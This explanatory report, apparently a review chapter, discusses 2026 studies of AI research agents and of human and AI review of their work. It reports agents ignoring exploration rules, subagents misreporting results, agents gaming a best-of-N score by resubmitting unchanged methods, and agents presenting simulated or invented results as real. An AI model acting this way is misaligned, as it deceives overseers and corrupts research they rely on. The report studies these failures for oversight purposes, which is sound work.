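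## How well do agents choose questions, change course and interpret results?

One way to judge an agent's choices is to give it a real research question, let it decide how to get from there to a finished paper, and have an expert on the question grade the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this with the questions behind two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. The agents therefore could not find the answers online or remember them from training. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call this method *shadow evaluation*.

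### Six days on somebody else's question

One question was about the structure and controllability of "personas", the characters that a language model can take on. The other was about how to detect *distribution shift*, a difference between new data and the data a model learned from, in models that work on tables of data. The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped to set the budgets.

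Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for language-model calls, separate credits for training experiments, and access to the open web. It had five days, which the team later extended to six, and could check its remaining time and money at any moment. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a *subagent*, a second agent started for a single task. The subagent saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

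People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable rewrite. The agents did the rest, including hundreds of experiments and a lot of debugging. This surprised the team, because before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the distribution-shift paper scored 1. The reviewers found the experiments poorly motivated and the prose very hard to follow. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the distribution-shift paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

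The reviewers did find things to praise. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with, and each paper contained something of minor interest. For example, other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in many other situations. The personas agent found that training on only the *style* of such answers did not have this effect.

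### What the agents did with a disappointing result

The logs show that the agents started well but went wrong in how they tested and dropped ideas. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small synthetic or hand-picked dataset, and dropped it when the result was weak. Each then did the same with a less ambitious idea. The distribution-shift agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no good detector of this kind existed.

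A small experiment can also make a good method look useless. If a method's true effect is as large as the standard error of the test, a significance test at the usual 0.05 threshold detects it only about 17% of the time. An agent that tested six methods, all with a real effect of that size, would dismiss all six about a third of the time (0.83^6 ≈ 0.33). The failure of such a small pilot is a reason to run a larger test, and the agents had the money for one.

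A promising result could end the search early too. The personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods. It got some positive results from a quick test of the first method, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours.

Kirgis and colleagues had seen this habit in pilot runs and tried to prevent it with a rule that the agent could not start writing for 48 hours. But a subagent could lift the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, so a language model still made the decision. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on and later ignored them.

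The agents also left most of their money unspent. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

The automated reviews had given the agents many reasons to continue. The subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the experts' objections. For instance, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that every other statistic would fail, which was Nguyen's main complaint. But serious objections came in long lists alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They usually responded by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat, and neither agent started again with a different approach. The agents also relied too much on the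 most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

The two papers became more accurate but less interesting with each round, because the added caveats didn't answer the research question. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. These papers therefore failed for a different reason from the ones with invented data or misattributed scores, and a program that checked every number against a log would have passed them.

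### How much two cases can establish

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers were co-authors of the evaluation, had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. The agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report failure, which may have pushed them towards papers about negative results.

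The study also doesn't compare the agents with humans working under the same limits. The original papers took much longer and used far more computing, so the results can't show whether a good researcher would have produced something publishable in six days. The evidence about the agents' behaviour is stronger than the evidence about their grades, because it doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinions. A researcher with four days and $1,800 left would probably have kept looking for a better approach.

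To check that the problem was not specific to one model or its software, the team repeated the distribution-shift study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent almost all of the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly or write the paper. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with a real distribution shift, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution. Telling agents to spend more would therefore not be enough, because they also have to decide which experiments are worth the money.

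### When agents choose the question

The shadow evaluations gave agents a question that experts already considered worth asking, while a larger experiment let agents find their own. From 19 August to 12 November 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints. People chose the broad topics, models and budgets. The agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses, and produced 936 studies with code and data. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv led the project, and that most of the experiments used open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

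The project's team compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent preprints by people. The scores came from two AI judges, who did not know which papers were which. The Russian technology site iXBT gives these averages out of 10 in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026):

| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
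| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The gap in novelty looks small on this measure but much larger on another. Times Higher Education reports that 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human papers. It attributes these figures to the researchers who ran the study, but doesn't say whether people or a language model classified the papers. Both measures can be right, since a judge may give 7 out of 10 for novelty to a neat variation on an existing benchmark that introduces none of these.

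Part of the difference may arise because researchers abandon many projects and tend to write up the ones that seem new, while nearly every agent in this experiment published its study. The 89% and 20% figures therefore compare selected work with mostly unselected work. However, the same selection should have raised the human papers' scores for rigour, where the agents did better. According to the paper, agents without human direction also clustered around small open models and minor variants of existing benchmarks. Limited budgets could explain the small models, but they don't explain the lack of new ideas as easily.

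*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites work in which agents explored a narrower range of questions than people. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They found that models without a reasoning step tended to produce similar ideas.

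An agent's choice of question may also depend more on its instructions than it appears to. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly formed its own question and produced a finished paper on it. The kind of research it did depended on the one or two sentences that set the area and, within that area, on the procedure for forming a question. AI reviewers gave the five resulting papers low ratings for novelty and generality.

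The alphaXiv agents' high scores for rigour also need qualifying, because a judge who reads only the paper cannot tell whether the code behind it was correct. According to the study, when evaluation relied on text alone, agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in code. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* reports that testing important review objections by rerunning code and checking the data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. Those cases had already drawn objections, so half is not the error rate for all 936 studies. But it is far too high for a score of 9.32 to mean that the claims were reliable. Báo Mới adds that the laboratories' own reports of how much people had intervened had not been fully verified.

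### When the target is measurable

Agents seem to do much better when a program can score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe an Anthropic project in which agents looked for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of small language models. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception, flattering the user's opinions (*sycophancy*), and obeying disguised harmful requests.

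Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a short description of it, train the model for about 30 minutes and receive a score. It could then see what the other agents had tried and propose something else. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

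(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. If a method achieved 40% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 27%, but the geometric mean would be zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting the others. The agents never saw the test questions, and the system disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

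The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems. The top method beat the untrained model every time on a separate benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The gains persisted when the team tested selected methods on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. But Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

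The agents also had more attempts. Their result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while people supplied about four ideas per problem, so the agents' best score probably owed more to luck than the best human score did. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so any valid improvement would have won. The comparison is good evidence that an inexpensive search with feedback beats a few untested expert ideas, but not that the agents had better judgement than the experts.

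Errors of judgement do less damage when agents have a measurable target. In the shadow evaluations, an agent had to decide whether a weak result meant a bad idea or a bad experiment, and a wrong decision could waste the whole project. Here, a bad idea wasted half an hour of training, and the score helped to correct the mistake. People had also made some of the hardest decisions in advance by choosing the problems, the benchmarks and the rules. Those choices affected the results, since the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised for only one benchmark.

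Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas made better starting points. They gave 30 runs one human idea each and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, and the researchers suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on this kind of task. The experiment is a narrow test of that claim, because both groups had a survey of the same human literature and agents could abandon the human idea after a fair try.

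The agents' ideas were sometimes at least as original as the researchers'. A language-model judge gave the agents' winning method for sycophancy 39 for novelty and the human ideas 36. For power seeking, the scores were 42 and 41. Without a novelty requirement, the agents stayed close to the literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. When the team accepted only methods that the judge considered novel enough, the winners' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. In a separate audit, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. So agents can produce less conventional ideas on request, but someone still needs to find out which of them are good.

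Agents can also exploit a clear target. The team flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent exploited the best-of-N problem by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

### Do agents know when their findings are wrong?

A person could supervise agents with less effort if the agents could identify which of their findings were doubtful. This depends partly on *calibration*, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent gives 80% confidence to each of 50 findings, about 40 should prove correct. The evidence from research projects is mostly indirect, because agents seldom attach a probability to a finding.

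The agents' reviews of their own drafts in the shadow evaluations are the closest substitute. Most were "weak reject", while the experts chose "reject" and "strong reject", so the agents rated their papers too highly but were right that the papers weren't good enough. Kirgis and colleagues think that better calibrated reviews might have led the agents to change course. That may be optimistic, since the agents carried on after repeated rejections. Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the same reviewer would have recognised a good one.

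That ability to tell good work from bad is called *discrimination*, and an agent can be well calibrated without it. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a person decide which results to check. In separate tests on standard benchmarks, Kirgis and colleagues found that the latest models succeeded more often than older ones but were still poor at telling their successes from their failures. More capable agents may therefore make fewer mistakes without making the remaining ones easier to find.

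The evidence from 2025 is less encouraging still. The coding agent in *MLR-Bench* presented simulated results as real ones, so readers could not tell from its stated findings what it had done. The alphaXiv agents behaved better in at least one respect, because some of them publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Maier reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory to take part did so, 32 times in all and often within hours. It is reassuring that these agents were willing to check their work, but the corrections also mean that they had announced many findings too soon.

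### Is research judgement only a temporary gap?

There are good reasons to expect agents' judgement to improve. Most of the collaborators in the shadow evaluations underestimated the agents' engineering, and predictions about their judgement could prove just as wrong. More reasoning has already helped. In pilot runs with less reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the original authors.

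The self-reviews suggest a way to train better judgement. If a model can recognise a weak paper more easily than it can write a strong one, developers could reward it for papers that pass its own reviews. But a reviewer that rejected every draft may reject good papers too, and training with a flawed reviewer could teach an agent to get past the reviews without doing better research. The system in *Jr. AI Scientist* was not trained on its reviewer's feedback, yet it reported ablation studies it had not run when the reviewer asked for more.

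The failures in the shadow evaluations persisted with a different model, different agent software and explicit instructions to explore. Kirgis and colleagues also asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to study the pilot runs and then improve the agent software. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, much the same mistake the agents had made in their research. The team doubts that more time would have helped.

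Agents that succeed on measurable tasks may not be as good at choosing questions, because training and search both need feedback on what worked. An agent can learn within an hour that a training method failed, but the research community may take years to learn that a question was not worth asking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that on tasks that are hard to supervise, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. If so, an agent that only became better at writing convincing papers could seem to have better judgement.

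Even a temporary gap in judgement limits how much automation can speed up research. Members of the shadow evaluation team cite Amdahl's law in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Under this law, the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If agents did half of the work in a project 100 times faster and the other half took as long as before, the whole project would go about twice as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98). Laboratories that forecast much larger gains assume either that judgement will improve too or that measurable tasks make up most of the work that matters.

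The results so far describe models from mid-2026 and do not show whether the gap will close in two years or last for twenty. Kirgis and colleagues plan more shadow evaluations with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The next results would be much easier to interpret if a human team worked on the same question with the same six days and budget, and if reviewers did not know which paper was which.

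## When does review by people or by AI give false assurance?

Agents are still poor at telling their successes from their failures, so most pipelines end with a review by a person or another model. Suppose a pipeline produces 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the wrong claims but also rejects 10% of the sound ones. The reviewer then approves 82 claims, 72 sound and 10 wrong. Review has lowered the error rate from 20% to about 12%, which is a real improvement, but anyone who takes "approved" to mean "correct" will still accept 10 wrong claims.

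More generally, let b be the share of claims that are wrong, s the share of wrong claims that the reviewer catches, and f the share of sound claims that the reviewer rejects. Then

odds that an approved claim is wrong = b/(1 − b) × (1 − s)/(1 − f)

In the example, the odds that an approved claim is wrong are 0.25 × 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.14, which is a probability of 12%. Rejecting more claims doesn't by itself lower the error rate among those approved. A reviewer who rejected half of all claims at random would also catch half of the errors, but 0.5/0.9 would become 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the error rate would stay at 20%. Review gives false assurance when people trust the approved claims more than s and f justify.

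### How well people check an agent's work

Real reviewers can be about as good as the one in the example. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company each checked eight answers from an agent that searches the web. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves. They checked four answers in a standard interface that showed the agent's steps and screenshots, and four in a new one that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

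Accuracy was 73% with the standard interface and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. But the new interface raised participants' average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With 12 participants, the size of this effect is very uncertain, but it has a plausible explanation. The checklist was based on the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick.

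*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. In an earlier study by the same team, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. They judged 39% of wrong answers correctly when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly. In the team's first study, the agent had to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated one, and only three of the six users noticed.

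People find visible faults more easily than silent ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect, or code that visibly failed a check. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not expose the defect or misread the evidence of it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and led them to check more carefully.

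Rule checks in a pipeline remove crashes, missing files and unmatched numbers before a person sees the work. They are worth having, but the faults that remain are mostly silent, and reviewers have fewer warning signs than they would without the checks.

### Volume, fatigue and lost skill

A careful reviewer can also run out of time. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues normally review before merging it into shared code. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025.

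The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests without a written human comment roughly quadrupled. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

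Blind trust in AI does not seem to be the main cause. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as others to receive a human review, and they took about 20% longer to merge after their first review. The labels were not assigned at random, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits a shortage of reviewers' time better than reviewers becoming less careful.

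Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that people closed most human-AI co-written pull requests without any explicit review.

Reviewers also find fewer errors per hour of checking as agents improve. If 2% of claims are wrong and each claim takes half an hour to check, a reviewer who catches half of the errors works about 50 hours for each one caught. Staying alert is hard when errors are so rare, and skipping some checks may even be sensible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop giving them attention. This fatigue is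 a further reason to ask for fewer approvals, though it can't explain why approval at every stage scored below targeted guidance in the AutoResearchClaw experiment, where a script supplied the human input.

Over time, reviewers may lose the skill to find errors. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that as a machine takes over routine work, its operators get less practice but still have to handle the cases it gets wrong. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. This is good evidence that people learn less when AI does the work, but weaker evidence about whether experienced researchers lose skills they already have.

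### What a flat revert rate can show

The software company's coarse measures of quality hardly changed as human review declined. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (*reverts*) fell slightly. Reverts should have risen if the company had suddenly begun merging a lot of code that broke its products, so He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

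The revert rate can't show that the code was as good as before, because it depends on two things:

revert rate = share of changes with a fault × chance that someone notices the fault and undoes the change

If faults became twice as common and people noticed half the share they used to, the revert rate would stay the same. Developers may also repair a fault instead of reverting the change. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The extra fixes could have addressed new faults or a backlog of old ones, and the researchers had no records to show which. Somewhat reassuringly, in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

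Research offers even less of this kind of feedback. Faulty software may crash or draw customer complaints, but a paper with a wrong conclusion can go unchallenged for years. A low rate of retractions or corrections is therefore weak evidence that review is working.

### Are AI reviewers better than human ones?

AI reviewers don't run out of time, and human review is not a high standard to beat. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

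Developers often test an AI reviewer by comparing its verdicts with past human decisions. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer reached a *balanced accuracy* of 69% on this test. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so tossing a coin would give 50%. A score of 69% is respectable given how often human committees disagree, but it measures agreement with people rather than whether the papers were right. Even if past decisions were always right and both rates were 69%, such a reviewer would lower the error rate in the opening example only to 10%, and it would reject 25 of the 80 sound claims.

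Kim and colleagues instead asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A criticism passed if it was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. For the best AI reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.2, 60.0% of criticisms passed, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewer's limit of five criticisms may have helped it leave out trivial ones, since human reviews contained nine on average. Still, experts in the relevant fields made the ratings, and about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms covered issues that no human reviewer had raised.

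Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University got a more dramatic result from weaker evidence. Times Higher Education reports that they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from a paid reviewing service and had a Claude Opus model review the same papers. Another model, GPT-5.5, preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

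Musgrave objects in a newsletter post that the judges did not see the papers, so they could tell whether a criticism was clear and detailed but not whether it was true. The judges also followed the service's rubric, which may reward a thorough list of faults more than a reviewer's judgement of which fault matters. Language models are known to favour text written by AI, so the 100% figure adds little. The editors' preference is harder to dismiss, but it rests on only ten pairs. A newer Claude model helped Musgrave, and its review of the paper raised several of these objections. This is some evidence for AI review, though not for King and Worthington's study.

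AI reviewers have weaknesses too. Kim and colleagues list 16, including poorly grasping the conventions of specialised fields, losing track of long documents, and criticising minor issues excessively. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites research in which agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT model raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for people, but covered only 46% of the concerns the study classed as essential. AI reviewers also asked for additional experiments more often than people did. Such requests led the agent in *Jr. AI Scientist* to invent results.

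Most of these comparisons used papers by people, who had presumably run the experiments they described. Papers from automated pipelines are a harder test. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, argues that current AI reviewers are not designed to detect invented citations or methods that differ from the code, so its developers combined reviews by human experts with an audit of the underlying files. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment called BadScientist, in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers under the most successful form of attack. This worst case shows that a review based only on the text can fail badly when the author is trying to please the reviewer, but it does not show how often fabricated papers get through in practice.

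### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

A second approval adds assurance only if the reviewers miss different errors. In the opening example, an equally good, independent second reviewer would miss five of the ten wrong claims that got past the first, and the error rate would fall from 12% to 7%. If both reviewers always made the same decisions, the error rate would stay at 12%.

A model that reviews its own work, or the work of a similar model, is likely to miss many of the mistakes in it, because the author model has usually corrected the ones it can recognise before submitting the draft. Those that remain are mostly ones it can't recognise, and a similar model will probably miss many of them too. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are wrong, and the reviewer catches only two of them while rejecting eight of the 80 sound ones. It approves 90 claims, of which 18 are wrong, so the error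 rate is still 20% and the review has given no one more reason to believe the results.

Ding and colleagues give several reasons to expect such overlap. Language models share training data and blind spots, and they tend to give higher scores to text that resembles what they would write. In a debate between models, one may abandon a correct answer because another confidently states a wrong one. Ding and colleagues also cite a large audit in which LLM judges gave stable scores on repeated tests but were severely biased towards answers in particular positions, so consistent scores don't show that a judge is reliable. Revising a draft until the pipeline's own reviewer approves worsens the problem, because it favours drafts whose faults the reviewer fails to detect.

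Some evidence suggests that models from different companies overlap in the criticisms they make. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers raised similar criticisms 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. A shared criticism is not necessarily a shared mistake, because two good reviewers should sometimes find the same fault. But the result suggests that three AI reviewers give less varied criticism than three people.

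The overlap is only partial, since the subagent raised useful objections in the shadow evaluations. AI review is therefore worth having for the faults it finds, even when its approval means little. For approval to count as evidence, Ding and colleagues recommend a check whose errors are less correlated with the author's, such as running the code, measuring performance on held-out data, or asking a person with access to the true answer.

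Adding an AI reviewer can also weaken the human review beside it. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, points out that reviewers who know in advance what an AI report will cover may investigate different questions, even if they see the report only after submitting their own reviews. This helps if they turn to questions that the AI handles badly. But if they assume the AI has checked the statistics, a mistake in them that the AI misses may be published without anyone having looked for it.

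### How a handoff can make unchecked work look checked

Readers usually trust a person's approval more than a model's, so a superficial human review can be more misleading. Ding and colleagues argue that an unchecked result is most likely to start looking like a checked one when the agent hands it to a person. Readers who hear that a person approved a result will assume that the person examined it. But the person may have seen only the text and plots, while the fault was in the code or in the choice among runs. The recorded approval looks the same whether the review took a day or a minute. Later readers then check less carefully, so the fault may survive longer than it would have without the review.

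For example, reviewers of the AI Scientist's workshop paper could not realistically have discovered from the manuscript that the training and test data overlapped. Luo and colleagues' automated auditor also did little better than chance when it saw only finished papers. Ding and colleagues describe a related experiment by Wang and Wang (2026), in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, because many different faults in the code could produce the same output. It began to succeed once the feedback could draw on the code.

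One could reply that a partial review is still better than none. The opening example supports this, since even a mediocre reviewer removed ten of the 20 errors. Naming a responsible person may also improve the review. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The harm comes from readers who overestimate what the reviewer checked, and from reviewers who couldn't have found the fault however hard they tried. A reviewer therefore needs the evidence that could reveal each kind of fault:

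| What the reviewer has to decide | What the reviewer needs to see |
|---|---|
| Does the experiment test the question? | The question and plan as they stood before the results, and the code that splits the data and calculates the metric |
| Is the reported result typical of what the pipeline produced? | The trace log, including failed and discarded runs, and the rule for choosing among them |
| Did the agent replace something it couldn't find or run? | A list of assumptions, estimates and missing data |
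| Did an automatic check raise a doubt? | Every warning, including those after which the pipeline continued, as in the T10 study |
| Does the evidence support the claim? | A link from the claim to the original log or code, as well as the agent's summary |

Giving a reviewer the full record of an agent's steps at once would not work. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies found such records long and repetitive, and missed errors in them. Linking each claim to its evidence lets a reviewer examine a few claims closely. Showing the reviewer the question and design before the agent's conclusion should also help, because Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI decision if they see it before forming their own.

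Access to the evidence does little for a reviewer who doesn't understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain the design, the behaviour of the code and the results without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on that piece would stop until they could. The proposal has not yet been tried, and a researcher could understand an experiment thoroughly and still share the agent's mistaken view of it. But the audits would expose cases where people approved work they didn't understand.

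The approval should state what the reviewer did. For example, the reviewer could write "Checked the data split and the metric, read the log of discarded runs, did not rerun the experiment." This takes a few seconds, and the next reader will then know that nobody has yet reproduced the result.

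## How do AI laboratories divide research between agents and people?

OpenAI and Anthropic use agents on a far larger scale than any of the experiments described so far, and in 2026 both companies published figures on how much of their research the agents do. Nearly all of the figures are self-reported, and each company chose what to count and has an interest in how the result looks. Both report that agents write most of the code and run many of the experiments, while people choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers.

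### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The company says that, for now, people choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and make the final decision on whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

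Before an agent starts on a "well-defined" task, a person still has to choose the baseline, the metric and the result that would count against the hypothesis.

OpenAI also measured how often its agents succeeded. An AI classifier judged the outcomes from records of researchers' sessions, and the company grouped tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. However, in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, somebody intervened at least once. This is compatible with the claim about the intern, which by definition works under human direction, but it means that successful tasks of this length were typically the joint work of agents and people.

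The intervention figure doesn't show how much people contributed. Supplying a missing file name counts as one intervention, and so does stopping the agent from testing the wrong hypothesis. The analysis also leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish. Those probably include many open-ended questions, where agents in the shadow evaluations made their worst decisions.

To find out what researchers use agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code dominated in January. By August every category had grown, particularly technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the tokens. That fits the statement that people set the priorities, although tokens are a poor measure of influence. A plan can take a few dozen tokens while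 a program takes thousands, so the planning share would barely change if a researcher let an agent choose her next project.

The division of work also varies a lot within OpenAI. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of agent computing a day at public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in that organisation as a researcher, including project managers and infrastructure staff. Fortune (2026) reports that a few people seem comfortable running many agents and that most use them "more sparingly and hesitantly".

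### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic tried to measure directly how much of its research AI leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes measuring how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people can oversee the agents, and how the company allocates computing power.

Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find the problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human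 involvement.

In the earlier study of methods A and B, a researcher working at AL3 might ask an agent to write the training code, read the code herself, and then tell the agent to run it with ten seeds. At AL4, she would ask whether A beats B, and the agent would design and run the comparison under her supervision. At AL5, the agent would compare A and B without anyone asking it to.

Anthropic drew on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. By this self-reported measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none of the measured work had reached AL5.

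The single figure of 26% hides how much depends on the line between AL3 and AL4. Suppose 90% of the work truly belongs to those two levels, and the rating model wrongly promotes one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4. If y is the true share at AL4, then

0.26 = y + 0.1 × (0.9 − y)

which gives y ≈ 0.19. If the model instead missed one in five of the tasks that Claude led and made no other mistakes, the true share would be 0.26/0.8, or about 33%. Neither error rate comes from Anthropic. They show that modest and plausible mistakes could move the result by seven points either way, and rating more tasks with the same model would not reduce the error.

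Human raters would also disagree about some tasks, but comparing their ratings might make mistakes easier to detect. A Claude model that rates Claude's work may have the same blind spots as the agent it rates, or accept that agent's own account of how much it did. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

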